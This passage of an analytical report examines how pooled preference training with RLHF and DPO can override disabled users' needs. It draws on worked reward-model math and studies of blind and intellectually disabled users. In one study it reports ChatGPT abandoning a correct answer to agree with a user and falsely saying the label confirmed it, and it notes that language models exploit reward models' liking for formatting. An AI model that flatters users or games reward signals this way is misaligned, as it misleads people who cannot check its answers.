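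A model that follows instructions closely also leaves out what they leave out. Nagarajan asked three models to describe 50 artworks, with a prompt that called for colours, textures and mood but not layout. All 150 descriptions mentioned colour, but fewer than one in five used a word such as "left" or "foreground", though blind visitors need to know where things are to picture a scene. The models may have been able to describe layout, but whoever wrote the prompt had to think to ask for it.

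### Which judgements proxies can make

Many access needs are easy to check once somebody has pointed them out. A sighted rater needs no insight into blindness to see quickly whether every step has a keyboard shortcut. So for failures like the green button, the second premise is mostly about attention. Raters with a written rule, or an AI judge with the same rule in its rubric, could probably catch most of these failures. Raters without a rule may still choose the better answer more often than not, as the sighted people did with image descriptions, but they will tend to miss the same things each time.

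Rules help much less in judging how much detail is enough, whether a kind remark is patronizing, or whether a set of directions makes someone less afraid to cross a road. Disabled people know things about these questions that others don't, and proxies err in consistent directions. Nearly all of this evidence concerns vision or offensive language, and consists of ratings and preferences. None of these studies had disabled people try to complete a task using the answer a proxy had picked, which would be the clearest test of the proxy's judgment.

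Recruiting disabled raters would still leave some proxy judgement. A blind rater who remembers colours is a proxy when judging for someone who has never seen them, and neither knows from experience what it is like to read with an intellectual disability.

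## How a minority's need is lost when ratings are pooled

Even if a developer recruits raters who use screen readers, so that nobody has to guess what they need, the developer still pools their choices with everyone else's and fits one reward model to them all. The third premise is that this favours the majority twice, first when the developer pools the ratings and again when it trains the language model against the reward model.

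A need can be lost in three ways, which call for different fixes. There may be no raters who have the need. There may be some, but too few to outweigh the rest. Or the better answer may depend on a fact that nobody recorded, such as whether the person asking can see the screen. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such facts hidden context, meaning any information that affects raters' choices but that the reward model doesn't receive.

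### A worked example

Take a question about how to share a document. Answer A is short and names the button to click. Answer B is longer and gives a keystroke for every step. Most raters choose A with probability 0.8, while raters who need keystrokes choose it with probability 0.1. (These numbers are invented.) If 16% of raters need keystrokes, the pooled probability of choosing A is

0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.688

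The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of log(0.688 / 0.312) = 0.79 in favour of A. The language model then trains against that gap. The best balance between reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a known solution, which Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) set out in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. For two answers it comes to

π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

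If the starting model gives A and B equally often and the penalty weight β is 0.1, the trained model favours A by exp(7.9), or about 2,700 to 1. It gives answer A practically every time, even though the raters split only roughly two to one.

| Raters who need keystrokes | Pooled probability of choosing A | Reward gap | Trained model's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.800 | 1.39 | 1,000,000 to 1 for A |
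| 2% | 0.786 | 1.30 | 450,000 to 1 for A |
| 16% | 0.688 | 0.79 | 2,700 to 1 for A |
| 43% | 0.499 | −0.004 | about even |
| 50% | 0.450 | −0.20 | 7 to 1 for B |

Raising the share of raters who have the need from zero to 16% cuts the odds against answer B from a million to one to 2,700 to one, a difference no user would notice. Even 16% is a high estimate for a single need, since it is the WHO's figure for all significant disabilities combined. The model favors answer B only when the group exceeds three-sevenths of raters, about 43%, so proportional representation alone does not help. A developer could instead give the group's ratings extra weight. Each rating would have to count about four times if the group were 16% of raters, and about 37 times if it were 2%. Everyone would then get answer B, including the people who like it less.

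Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse" and show that it can happen even when the reward model represents raters' preferences perfectly. With no penalty for drifting from the starting model, a 51% majority is enough to make the trained model give the majority's answer every time. With the penalty, the starting model's biases also carry over. In the example, a starting model that favoured B by 100 to 1 would still favour A by 27 to 1 after training. A model that learned from web pages full of "click here" probably starts out favouring A, and it may write answers like B so rarely that raters never get the chance to choose one.

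The 2,700 to 1 odds assume perfect optimization, and real training may stop well short of it. Xiao and colleagues note that OpenAI seems to stop training early, which limits the effect. The odds also depend heavily on β, and at β = 1 they would be 2.2 to 1, the same as the raters' split. Real answers can also include both the button and the keystroke, which would suit nearly everyone.

Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, which makes the model give answers in the proportions that the reward model implies. In tests on two small models, it reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%. Matching proportions makes sense for matters of opinion, where a model might reasonably reflect the range of views, but it is a poor way to meet an access need. In the example, the model would give the keystrokes at random 31% of the time, whether or not the user was blind.

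### When nobody records who is asking

The deeper problem is that A is better for some people and B for others, but the reward model receives the same prompt from both groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so preference training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

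Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives. With only two answers, this amounts to majority vote. Shirali and colleagues showed that DPO ranks answers the same way. Under this rule, a strong need can count for little more than a mild preference. If the raters who need keystrokes rejected A every time, the pooled probability would fall only from 0.688 to 0.672, and the trained model would still favour A by 1,300 to 1. Pairwise choices also don't record the reason for a preference, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out.

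With three or more possible answers, pooling can also favour a compromise that few people strongly prefer. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal groups of readers. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Averaging the groups' rewards ties long and short summaries for first place, but DPO favours the medium ones. People who want rich image descriptions and people who struggle with long texts could both lose out this way.

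More ratings of the same kind would not solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when the context is hidden, even unlimited pairwise choices cannot always reveal which answer does the most good on average. Anonymous choices don't even show whether there are distinct groups. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that a split population and a uniformly indecisive one can produce identical data. The pooled 68.8% in the example could also come from identical raters who each choose A 68.8% of the time.

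Asking the same rater twice tells these cases apart. In the example, two different raters would disagree 43% of the time, but one rater would contradict themselves only 30% of the time. If all raters were alike, both figures would be 43%. This assumes that raters judge afresh the second time instead of remembering their first choice. Saravanan and colleagues also recommend letting raters decline to choose, because a forced choice hides those who found neither answer better, such as a blind rater who could use neither.

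Repeated ratings show how much lasting disagreement there is but not what each group wants. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of training methods, says that researchers cannot identify the types of rater from pairwise choices alone and would need raters to rank three or more answers. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) also argue for three-way comparisons in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*.

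Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a method that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on ratings collected under two instructions, one asking for helpful answers and the other for harmless ones. When they mixed the two sets without labels, the share of variation in scores explained by the answers fell to 0.53, from 0.89 for the helpful set and 0.77 for the harmless set. Developers can tell from such a drop that something is missing, but they still have to find out what it is.

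### When the prompt states the need

If the prompt includes "I use a screen reader", the reward model can learn a different reward gap for such prompts. Suppose that only people who need keystrokes rate the responses to these prompts. The gap becomes log(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.20, and the same optimization that overrode the group's need now makes the trained model favour B, the response they need, by about 3.5 billion to 1.

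More likely, the original mixed pool rates these prompts too. If the other raters ignore the sentence about the screen reader, A wins by 2,700 to 1 as before. If the sentence lowers their chance of choosing A from 0.8 to 0.4, the pooled probability of choosing A is 0.352 and B wins by about 450 to 1. B wins whenever the other raters' chance of choosing A is below about 0.58, so the model would still learn the right answer even if they chose the wrong one slightly more than half the time.

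Once a user states the need, the problem is therefore whether raters can judge well on that user's behalf, rather than how many raters share the need. A written rule could probably settle this for keystrokes but not for subtler needs. The training data must also include enough prompts that state a need for the reward model to learn from. Whether current models use a stated need well is a separate, empirical question, and users who don't mention the need still get answer A.

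### The MaxMin-RLHF impossibility result

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, gave an early proof that one reward model cannot suit every group. They define a group's alignment gap as the difference between the score of the best possible model for that group and the score of the model that pooled training produces, both measured by the group's own reward. Their theorem puts a floor under this gap:

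alignment gap ≥ C × ε × (1 − η)

Here η is the group's share of the ratings, ε measures how distinctive its choices are, and C collects technical constants, including β. With two groups and one pair of answers, ε is the difference between the groups' chances of choosing A, which is 0.7 in the worked example. So ε × (1 − η) is 0.588 for the people who need keystrokes and 0.112 for everyone else. These are also the distances between the pooled probability, 0.688, and each group's own probability, so both groups lose something, but the minority loses much more.

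The proof assumes that each group's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, and that there is enough data for chance errors to vanish. It also assumes that the reward model receives no information that distinguishes the groups, which is false when a prompt states the need. The proof shows that the gap cannot be zero for a sufficiently distinctive group, but the gap could still be too small to matter, so "impossibility" is a strong word for the result. When groups differ only in taste, a small gap may be an acceptable drawback of a shared model.

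Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments suggest that pooling ratings can lose the preferences of even a sizeable minority. They had GPT-4 play two groups of users with different preferences, and trained a single reward model on the pooled choices. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model correctly predicted 70% of the second group's choices. When the first group was twice as large, this fell to 49%, no better than chance. At ten to one it was 42%, so most of the drop had already occurred at two to one. Accuracy for the larger group stayed at about 72% throughout.

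Pooling does less harm when groups want similar things. In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün used DPO to train a model on the pooled choices of 5,000 simulated Americans about everyday problems. The benefit didn't differ significantly by age or income, and it rose only very slightly with education (a coefficient of 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1). The simulation did not include disability, and the language model that judged the results was a version of the one being trained.

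### Remedies and what they require

Researchers have proposed several ways to address the problem. They differ in what a developer has to know about the raters and the person who later uses the model.

| Remedy | Needed about raters | Needed about the user |
|---|---|---|
| State the need in the prompt | Whether they can judge such prompts | The need itself |
| Weight the group's ratings more | Who belongs to the group | Nothing |
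| Maximize the worst-off group's reward | Their group, or which choices came from the same person | Nothing |
| Train a reward model for each group | Their group, or which choices came from the same person | Which group the user resembles |
| Train a reward model for each person | Which choices came from the same person | Some past choices, or a profile |

Chakraborty and colleagues' solution is the worst-off rule. Their program sorts raters into clusters by their choices, fits a reward model to each cluster, and repeatedly adjusts the language model to help whichever cluster is doing worst. In one test, a standard model trained on a ten-to-one mix beat the starting model in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The worst-off rule raised these to 58% and 60%, so helping the minority did not hurt the majority. However, GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and the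 program had to find only two clearly different groups.

Shirali and colleagues object that the worst-off rule has no definite answer when the rewards come from pairwise choices. Such choices fix only the differences between rewards, so each group's zero point is arbitrary. If B's reward is set to zero for everyone in the worked example, A is worth 1.39 to most people and −2.20 to those who need keystrokes, and the rule picks B. If A's reward is set to zero instead, the raters' choices are unchanged, but B is now worth −1.39 to most people and 2.20 to the others, and the rule picks A.

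Shirali and colleagues conclude that the natural goal is the average reward across users, which doesn't depend on the zero points. But averaging would not help the minority here, because the average gap is 0.84 × 1.39 − 0.16 × 2.20 = 0.81 in favour of A, slightly more than pooling gives. They accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people extra weight.

Access needs avoid the objection because they have a natural zero point, which is whether the person can finish the task. Most people can finish it with either answer, but some can finish it only with B, so the worst-off rule picks B. Developers would have to ask raters which answer they preferred and also whether each answer worked for them. The rule still produces a single model for everyone, though. Some people with intellectual disabilities might be unable to follow a long list of keystrokes, in which case no single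 answer would serve both groups.

Separate reward models avoid that conflict. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters, 20 of whom preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. A single reward model correctly predicted 46.9% of their choices. When the researchers sorted the choices into three clusters and fitted a reward model to each, accuracy rose to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The group that had been best served became the worst served, but accuracy for that group still rose from 56.2% to 63.5%.

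That result is promising, but it comes from a very controlled setting. The groups were equal in size, so the experiment is better evidence of how incompatible preferences interfere with each other than of what happens to a small minority. The reward models were simple statistical classifiers, and Gopinadh and colleagues did not use them to train a language model. The clusters did not closely match the true groups. A system with real users would also have to decide which cluster each person belongs to, and a wrong guess could give a blind user the sighted group's answers.

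Gârbacea (2026) goes further in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, arguing that pooled training serves an average user who may not exist. She replies to the objection that current chatbots already satisfy hundreds of millions of people by noting that overall satisfaction can hide poor service to those whose preferences differ from the majority's. She also addresses the concern that personal models would undermine shared standards, arguing that style, format and level of detail should vary from person to person but factual accuracy and safety should not. Under this rule, a model could give some users keystrokes instead of button colours.

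Few people will rate enough answers to train their own reward model from scratch. Methods reviewed in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) therefore learn a few shared dimensions from everybody's choices, then estimate each person's position on them from a handful of that person's choices. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that training a model for each cluster of people, rather than for each person, gives each model more data but fits individual wishes less well because it blurs the differences between the cluster's members.

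Inferring what someone wants from their history is also hard. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 pairs of answers of similar general quality, only one of which met a particular user's criteria. Without information about the user, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer at most 76% of the time. Adding the user's raw history made reward models less accurate. They did better when another model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria, and they were close to perfect when given the true criteria. The questions concerned the arts, lifestyle and society, not disability, but the results suggest that models can use a plainly stated need much more easily than one they must infer from past conversations.

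Inferring users' needs also reduces their privacy. Gârbacea warns that preferences can reveal health conditions, and a system that infers that someone needs instructions as keystrokes has nearly inferred that they are blind. Some users would be glad not to have to explain themselves, but others would want to decide whom they tell.

Personal reward models do not remove the need to recruit disabled raters either. Park and colleagues' mathematical guarantees assume that the raters' preferences together cover every shared dimension. If nobody in the training data ever needed keystrokes, the model may have no dimension for that need, and a new user's choices would have nothing in the model to match.

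## How well models serve blind and screen-reader users

The fourth premise is that preference-trained models serve disabled users worse than other users. Blind people are a good group to test it on because several studies have followed them through real tasks with chatbots. The earlier premises imply that if raters like long answers full of headings, lists and bold text, preference training will exaggerate that liking. This should make the models worse for someone who has to listen to every word and symbol, but that prediction is partly wrong.

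### How a screen reader moves through an answer

Screen-reader users save time by jumping through an answer instead of hearing all of it. One programmer in *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) pressed H to reach the next heading, B for the next button and E for the next block of code. Users can also jump between lists. These shortcuts rely on labels in the page's code, so they skip a line that only looks like a heading.

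A screen reader also announces structure, such as "heading level 2" or "link", along with the text and any stray symbols. A listener can't tell where a link leads if its only text is "here". Tables are even harder to follow, because a listener hears the column heading and the cell one after the other, while a sighted reader sees them together.

Longer answers take listeners more time to hear. At 300 words a minute (a speed chosen for illustration), a 600-word answer takes two minutes, and a user who misses a step has to go back and find it. Kodandaram and colleagues cite earlier research in which blind people spent an average of 106 seconds getting through search results, compared with about 36 seconds for sighted people. Their own participants said a forum thread of 20 posts could take 25 to 30 minutes to hear.

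### The liking for long, formatted answers

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models all tended to favour answers with lists, bold text, links and emojis. Reward models also favoured longer answers that were no better than short ones. Adding biased examples amounting to less than 1% of the training data gave the reward model a strong preference for the format in those examples. Language models then learn to exploit this preference, since adding bullet points is easier than improving an answer.

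Some of this preference may come more from the reward models than from the raters. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues made pairs of answers in which one exaggerated a single feature, such as length, list-like structure or agreement with the user. Reward models scored the exaggerated answer higher more than 60% of the time, although in human preference labels these features were associated on average with slightly lower ratings. A reward model can thus turn a weak or inconsistent human preference into a strong, consistent one, and recruiting different raters would not necessarily prevent this.

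### What screen-reader users ask for

Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed 14 blind people who used both chatbots and accessibility forums, where blind people help one another with software. Ten preferred structured, step-by-step answers over conversational paragraphs. One explained that she could jump between lists, while "a giant block of text is almost impossible to skim". Another lost track when a chatbot put five actions into one sentence. Typical raters also prefer structured answers. A model that has learned to answer in numbered steps may suit a screen-reader user better than one that writes elegant prose.

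The agreement is mostly about form. Eight participants wanted instructions for their own screen reader and browser, because a command for VoiceOver on a Mac doesn't work in JAWS on Windows. Some wanted each step to include what they should hear if it worked. A sighted rater has no reason to notice when either is missing, and could give top marks to a tidy numbered list in which every step depends on seeing the screen.

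Length is a less clear case. Four participants complained of wordy answers that buried the steps, even after they had asked for short ones. But blind and low-vision people tended to rate longer image descriptions higher in the study by Kreiss and colleagues, and blind raters have liked longer descriptions of lectures. Screen-reader users benefit from detail that replaces sight, but usually not from a paragraph of background before the first keystroke. A reward model that favours length in general will encourage both.

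These numbers come from open-ended interviews, so the four people who did not ask for structured steps may not have thought to mention them. Nobody asked the participants to choose between pairs of answers. All but two were intermediate or expert screen-reader users, and beginners may want something different.

### Programmers and the same answer in two views

In a study by Chen and colleagues, 16 screen-reader users, 13 of them totally blind, tried GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that writes and edits code. They spent about an hour on a set programming task, then used Copilot in their own work for two weeks. During the task, checking Copilot's output took them longer than anything else they did, at 11.7 of the 38.3 minutes of human effort, compared with 7.5 minutes for writing and setting up requests.

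Copilot can show the same reply in two ways. The message list keeps headings, buttons and code blocks, so users can jump between them. The "accessible view" puts everything into a single plain-text window that users can navigate with only the arrow keys. Some participants preferred the message list for its structure, and others preferred the accessible view for its simplicity. But formatting that helped in the message list could get in the way in the accessible view, which sometimes exposed raw formatting marks or presented tables in a way that one participant found hard to interpret. Participants also complained that replies were too long, and suggested more headings and a table of contents.

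Copilot helped participants learn new programming languages, turn screenshots of code into text and design visual interfaces. One man had mostly avoided interface work because he couldn't see the result. He now had Copilot build the interface and check screenshots of it before a sighted colleague took a final look. Participants counted 16 of the 31 experiences they recorded as satisfactory and 15 as unsatisfactory.

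Only one of the 16 participants met every requirement of the set task. Four sighted professional engineers had tried the tasks beforehand using Copilot, and typically finished or nearly finished in 20 to 40 minutes. The comparison can't show how much of this large apparent gap in service is due to blindness rather than skill, because the engineers all had at least five years' professional experience, while the participants included students and two masseurs.

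### When users prefer what helps them less

Blind people's stated preferences are also an imperfect guide to what serves them. In *Q&A or Document-Based?*, Cipriano, Zhao and colleagues (2026) created two fictional worlds and described each in 25 linked documents. Sixteen screen-reader users explored one world by reading well-structured web pages and the other by questioning a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then described each world from memory.

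| Measure | Documents | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Different documents visited | 11.4 | 9.3 |
| Topics recalled | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| Errors in the description | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| People who thought they learned more this way | 6 | 10 |
| People who did learn more this way | 11 | 5 |

The researchers saw no invented facts in the chatbot's answers. But users had to know what to ask, and couldn't tell how much they had missed. Even so, about half the participants preferred the chatbot overall.

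Developers who trained a model on these people's preferences would be training it partly on a mistaken impression. However, the study compared whole ways of reading, not pairs of answers, and the documents came with raised maps and diagrams that users could touch. The study also included no sighted people, who might well make the same mistake. It gives more support for measuring whether an answer worked than for the claim that chatbots serve blind people worse than sighted people.

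### When the model assumes the user can see

ChatGPT's live video feature lets a user point a phone's camera at something and talk about it. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) tested it with eight people, six blind and two with low vision, on tasks such as comparing spice bottles, finding an umbrella and locating a lift. The feature did well when the object was still and in view. It correctly picked the chocolate bar with the most cocoa, and told a man how to tilt a label to reduce the glare.

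ChatGPT also repeatedly asked people to do things that required sight. When one woman wanted the details on a bottle's label, it asked whether she could read them herself. It suggested that another check a sign or ask someone nearby. Six of the eight found such prompts confusing or frustrating. One concluded that the system "was trained for sighted people", which is a fair description of its behaviour, though she had no way to know how OpenAI had trained it.

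Several participants tried to coach ChatGPT. One began his conversations by saying that he was blind and in an unfamiliar room. Another asked it to describe a cup in non-visual language, and ChatGPT asked him what colour the cup was. Coaching occasionally helped, as when a woman with some sight said she couldn't make out the glass doors and ChatGPT directed her towards the bright light coming through them. Usually, though, it went back to visual instructions.

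Other failures had little to do with assumptions about sight. ChatGPT described a staircase behind one user when there was none. It said it would describe the scene as the camera moved, then stayed silent until someone spoke, so one participant asked eighteen times whether it could see the umbrella. It also dropped a correct answer when a user questioned it. It had identified two sprays as ruby grapefruit, but when the user asked whether they were peppermint citrus, it agreed and repeatedly said that this was printed on the label, which a sighted user could have checked by looking at the bottle.

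### Handing tasks to an agent

A computer-use agent carries out commands by clicking and typing, which could spare blind users from having to follow instructions at all. In a three-week diary study, *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people gave 1,258 commands to an agent in 12 Windows programs. The agent used GPT-5 and ran inside a screen-reader-friendly program that the researchers built. It completed 52.5% of the commands, made some progress on another 34%, and failed on the rest. Four other models given the same commands had success rates between 37.9% and 48.5%.

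Annotators then looked for the reasons. An attempt could have more than one.

| Type of failure | Share of GPT-5's 597 unsuccessful attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on controls that were not there | 24.6% | Looking for password protection under the wrong tab in Word |
| Missing a hidden option | 21.4% | Stopping at the largest table visible in the menu |
| Following a familiar procedure | 17.1% | Applying Word's steps in OneNote |
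| Falling back on a default | 11.4% | Choosing preset margins instead of the ones requested |
| Losing track of earlier context | 10.2% | Being unable to return to the previous Excel sheet |

A sighted person who gave the agent the same commands would presumably have met the same failures, so the 52.5% doesn't show that the agent serves blind people worse. But a failure causes more trouble for a blind user. In one case, the agent wrongly reported that Word had no option for custom margins. A sighted user could open the menu and see the option, whereas a blind user would have to search the menus by ear or believe the agent. Agents also give blind and low-vision users very little accessible feedback about what the agent is doing, according to *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026).

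The success rate may also overstate the agent's ability, because some participants avoided sensitive tasks such as banking and stopped trying types of task that had failed before. However, developers have since released models much more capable than GPT-5. More capable agents would still not meet every request. Participants often wanted to have an unfamiliar screen explained or to learn a procedure for next time, and they wanted the agent to check with them before doing anything important.

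### Errors that users cannot check

The largest comparison of blind and sighted users comes from the American Foundation for the Blind. For *The AI Quagmire*, Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,070 disabled and 665 non-disabled Americans who used AI. Among the disabled participants, 44% used AI to describe images or read text aloud, compared with 26% of the non-disabled participants.

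Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, studied 622 people who used such descriptions, 290 of them blind or with low vision. Among the blind and low-vision users, 51% used them at least once a day, mostly to read text, compared with 9% of sighted users. Many blind people evidently find these tools worth using despite their faults.

Blind and low-vision users also reported more harm, with 21% saying that a mistake in a description had hurt them, compared with about 9% of sighted users. One person asked how to use a tube of ointment, and the AI told them to chew four tablets twice a day. Another would have made serious mistakes on a tax return if a human hadn't checked the AI's reading of the forms.

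This is direct evidence of worse outcomes, but it doesn't show that the descriptions themselves were worse. Someone who uses a tool every day has more chances to meet a bad error than someone who uses it once a month, so the rate of harm per description may be no higher for blind users. Blind people also use the tools for riskier tasks and can't compare the description with the picture. Among disabled users, 59% called the descriptions "mostly accurate", compared with 52% of non-disabled users. The disabled users may have had better results or noticed fewer of the errors.

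A model could reduce the danger by marking uncertain answers. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports research finding that AI systems often answer blind people's questions without signalling any doubt, even when the evidence is thin. Nine of the 14 people in the forum study wanted chatbots to disclose their limits. In this case, sighted people want much the same thing but can manage better without it.

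### Which failures preference training could explain

None of these studies compared a model before and after preference training, so any sorting of the failures by cause involves judgement.

| Failure | Likely main cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steps buried in a long answer | Preference training | Reward models favour length |
| Agreeing that grapefruit is peppermint | Preference training | Reward models favour agreement |
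| Asking a blind user to read a label | Preference training or missing knowledge | Few examples of conversations with blind people at either stage |
| "Click the green button" | Missing knowledge | Most online tutorials assume sight |
| Keyboard shortcuts that do not exist | Missing knowledge | The model fills a gap with a plausible guess |
| A staircase in the wrong place, a misread medicine label | Perception | The model misjudges what the camera shows |
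| Clicking on the wrong part of Word | Perception and missing knowledge | The model misreads the screen or relies on another program's layout |
| Silence while the camera moves | Interface | The system speaks only when spoken to |
| Raw formatting marks, unclear progress messages | Interface | The software presents the output badly |

Preference training is the main suspected cause in only a few rows. The errors that could most obviously cause physical harm are mainly failures of perception, which should become rarer as models improve, whoever the raters are. Better software could fix the interface failures without changing the model.

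But preference training can also be at fault when it fails to correct a habit the model learned from the web, such as giving blind people visual instructions. Raters could teach the model to stop, as they do with other bad habits, but they won't if they never see a prompt from a screen-reader user or don't notice what is wrong with the answer. The "missing knowledge" rows may therefore include failures that better preference data would have removed. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model, one with such data and one without, and counting how often each gives a blind user a step that requires sight.

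Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed 778 assistance tasks and argue that larger models and later changes to the interface can't resolve these failures, because designers have assumed that users can see, check results easily and make mistakes without serious harm. That seems too strong for misread labels and wrong turns, which are ordinary errors of perception. The argument is more convincing about checking results. A model that misreads one medicine label in a thousand is far safer than one that misreads one in twenty, but a blind user still needs a way to find out which label it misread.

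## What users with cognitive disabilities choose, and what helps them

In a study by Cipriano and colleagues, screen-reader users explored fictional worlds through a chatbot and through documents. Some thought they had learned more from the chatbot when they had actually learned more from the documents. A rater can similarly misjudge how much a single answer helped, because choosing an answer, preferring it and benefiting from it are different things.

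A choice is one click on one of two answers. A preference is a lasting tendency to choose one of them, so the person would probably pick it again next week even if the answers swapped positions. A benefit is how the answer helps the person, such as by letting them work out which bus to catch. Developers record choices, assume that preferences lie behind them, and hope that people prefer what benefits them. Even a slight preference shows up clearly over thousands of choices. But if raters have no preference, or their preferences conflict, the model learns little about what they want.

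Both the assumption and the hope are harder to defend for people with intellectual disabilities. Comparing two texts takes reading and memory, which they may find difficult, and a text can feel easy because it leaves out the difficult part.

### Training models on the choices of people with intellectual disabilities

Gao and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that trained models on disabled people's own choices. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach three open language models to simplify sentences from Austrian news reports. Each model then wrote 20 simplifications per sentence for thousands of new sentences. From these, thirteen people with a background in computational linguistics picked pairs of accurate, well-written simplifications that took different approaches, such as splitting a sentence or cutting part of it. The dataset, HF4ATS, contains 3,009 unique pairs, each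 judged by at least one person with an intellectual disability and at least one expert in text simplification.

The researchers kept the web tool as plain as possible for the 15 participants with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities. A tablet showed two short texts side by side, each with a button reading "I understand this text better", and the chosen text turned green. A support worker first read the instructions aloud and demonstrated the task. The tool had no "no difference" button, and it left out the original sentence to reduce reading. Four experts did the same task, and two of them saw the original sentence.

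Participants did not see the original sentences, which made the task easier but left them unable to tell whether a simplification was accurate. In one pair, the original sentence described a member of parliament, formerly the treasurer of an association, who was due to become his party's finance officer. One simplification called him a former member of parliament. The other called him the party's former treasurer, which was not in the original. A reader could find either version easier to understand and still be misinformed.

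Gao and colleagues then used DPO to train each of the three models twice, once on each group's choices. They left out the choices of three of the 15 participants. To measure consistency, they had included repeated pairs in the task, aiming for 40 to 45 per person, and shuffled which text appeared on the left.

| Measure | People with intellectual disabilities | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with their own earlier choices (kappa) | −0.05 to 0.30 | 0.38 to 0.76 |
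| Agreement with one another (alpha) | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0.25 to 0.54 |
| Chose the left-hand text | 36.65% | 47.44% |
| New choices that the trained models predicted | 44% to 52% | 61% |
| Reading difficulty of the trained models' texts (5.9 to 6.5 before DPO) | 5.7 to 6.2 | 4.0 to 4.8 |
| Chose the DPO model's text over the earlier model's, on average | 44% | 57% |

Self-agreement, or how often a person repeats their own choices, is known for only ten of the 15 participants, and for most of them it was close to chance. The most consistent participant had a kappa of 0.30, which means repeating about 65% of choices when chance would give 50%. The most consistent expert repeated about 88%.

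The models trained on the participants' choices predicted new ones no better than chance. Those trained on the experts' choices predicted new expert choices somewhat better, with about the same amount of data. They also wrote plainer German, according to a formula based on long words and sentence length. But they predicted the choices of the four most self-consistent participants with an accuracy of around 50%.

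In a final test, those four participants compared texts from the DPO models trained on their group's choices with texts from the same models before DPO, judging 50 pairs per model. They did not prefer any of the three DPO models significantly more often than its earlier version, and three of the four tended to prefer the earlier versions. The experts clearly preferred one of the three DPO models. They also preferred a second when the researchers excluded one expert, who preferred the earlier version of all three models and was the most self-consistent of the four.

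DPO can therefore work for simplification when it is trained on consistent choices. But the experts' result shows only that a model can learn to match experts' choices. The study did not test which version readers with intellectual disabilities understood better.

### Why the participants contradicted themselves

One explanation is that the two texts in each pair were too similar. The people who assembled the pairs were told to pick two good simplifications, preferably with the same information, so they had already removed the bad texts that a reader would reliably reject. Gao and colleagues report that participants sometimes struggled because the two texts were similar or equally suitable. The experts were fairly consistent on the same pairs, but they had professional rules to apply, and someone who always picks the text with shorter sentences will be consistent even if neither text is easier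 for them to read.

The task was also demanding, because participants had to remember both texts and judge how well they understood each one. In the final test, participants completed about 60 pairs an hour, compared with the experts' 180. For *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (2024), Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues gave a similar group of Austrians a memory test in which people repeat a growing string of digits. The median was 4.5 digits, compared with 7 for people without a disability.

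Position clearly affected choices too, since participants picked the right-hand text 63% of the time. They read that text last, so it may have been fresher in their minds. But position alone does not easily account for such low consistency. If 27% of choices were automatic picks of the right-hand text and the rest came from perfectly stable preferences, the left-hand share would match the observed 36.65%, but kappa would still be about 0.54. The effect could be larger if some people habitually picked the left and others the right, because the two habits would partly cancel out in the average. Picking by position dilutes the meaningful choices, but it does not push a model towards any kind of text, because the tool shuffled the sides.

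The bleakest possibility is that there was no preference to find. A kappa near zero doesn't prove this, because weak preferences can produce one. If someone leans towards one text in every pair and picks it with probability p, they will make the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Chance gives one half, so

kappa = (2p − 1)²

The ten participants' average kappa was 0.07, the score people would get if they picked their favourite 63% of the time. Given enough choices, preference training could use such a slight preference if the raters shared it. But these participants' agreement with one another was practically zero, so even a perfect record of one person's preferences might have been useless for predicting another's.

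The final test provides some evidence that participants did have preferences. Across the three models, the four participants chose the DPO version in 262 of 600 comparisons. Random clicking would give a result that far from half less than 1% of the time. They seem to have disliked something about the DPO versions, but it is unclear what. Two of the three models had drifted far in meaning from professional simplifications, but participants were least keen on the third, which had barely drifted.

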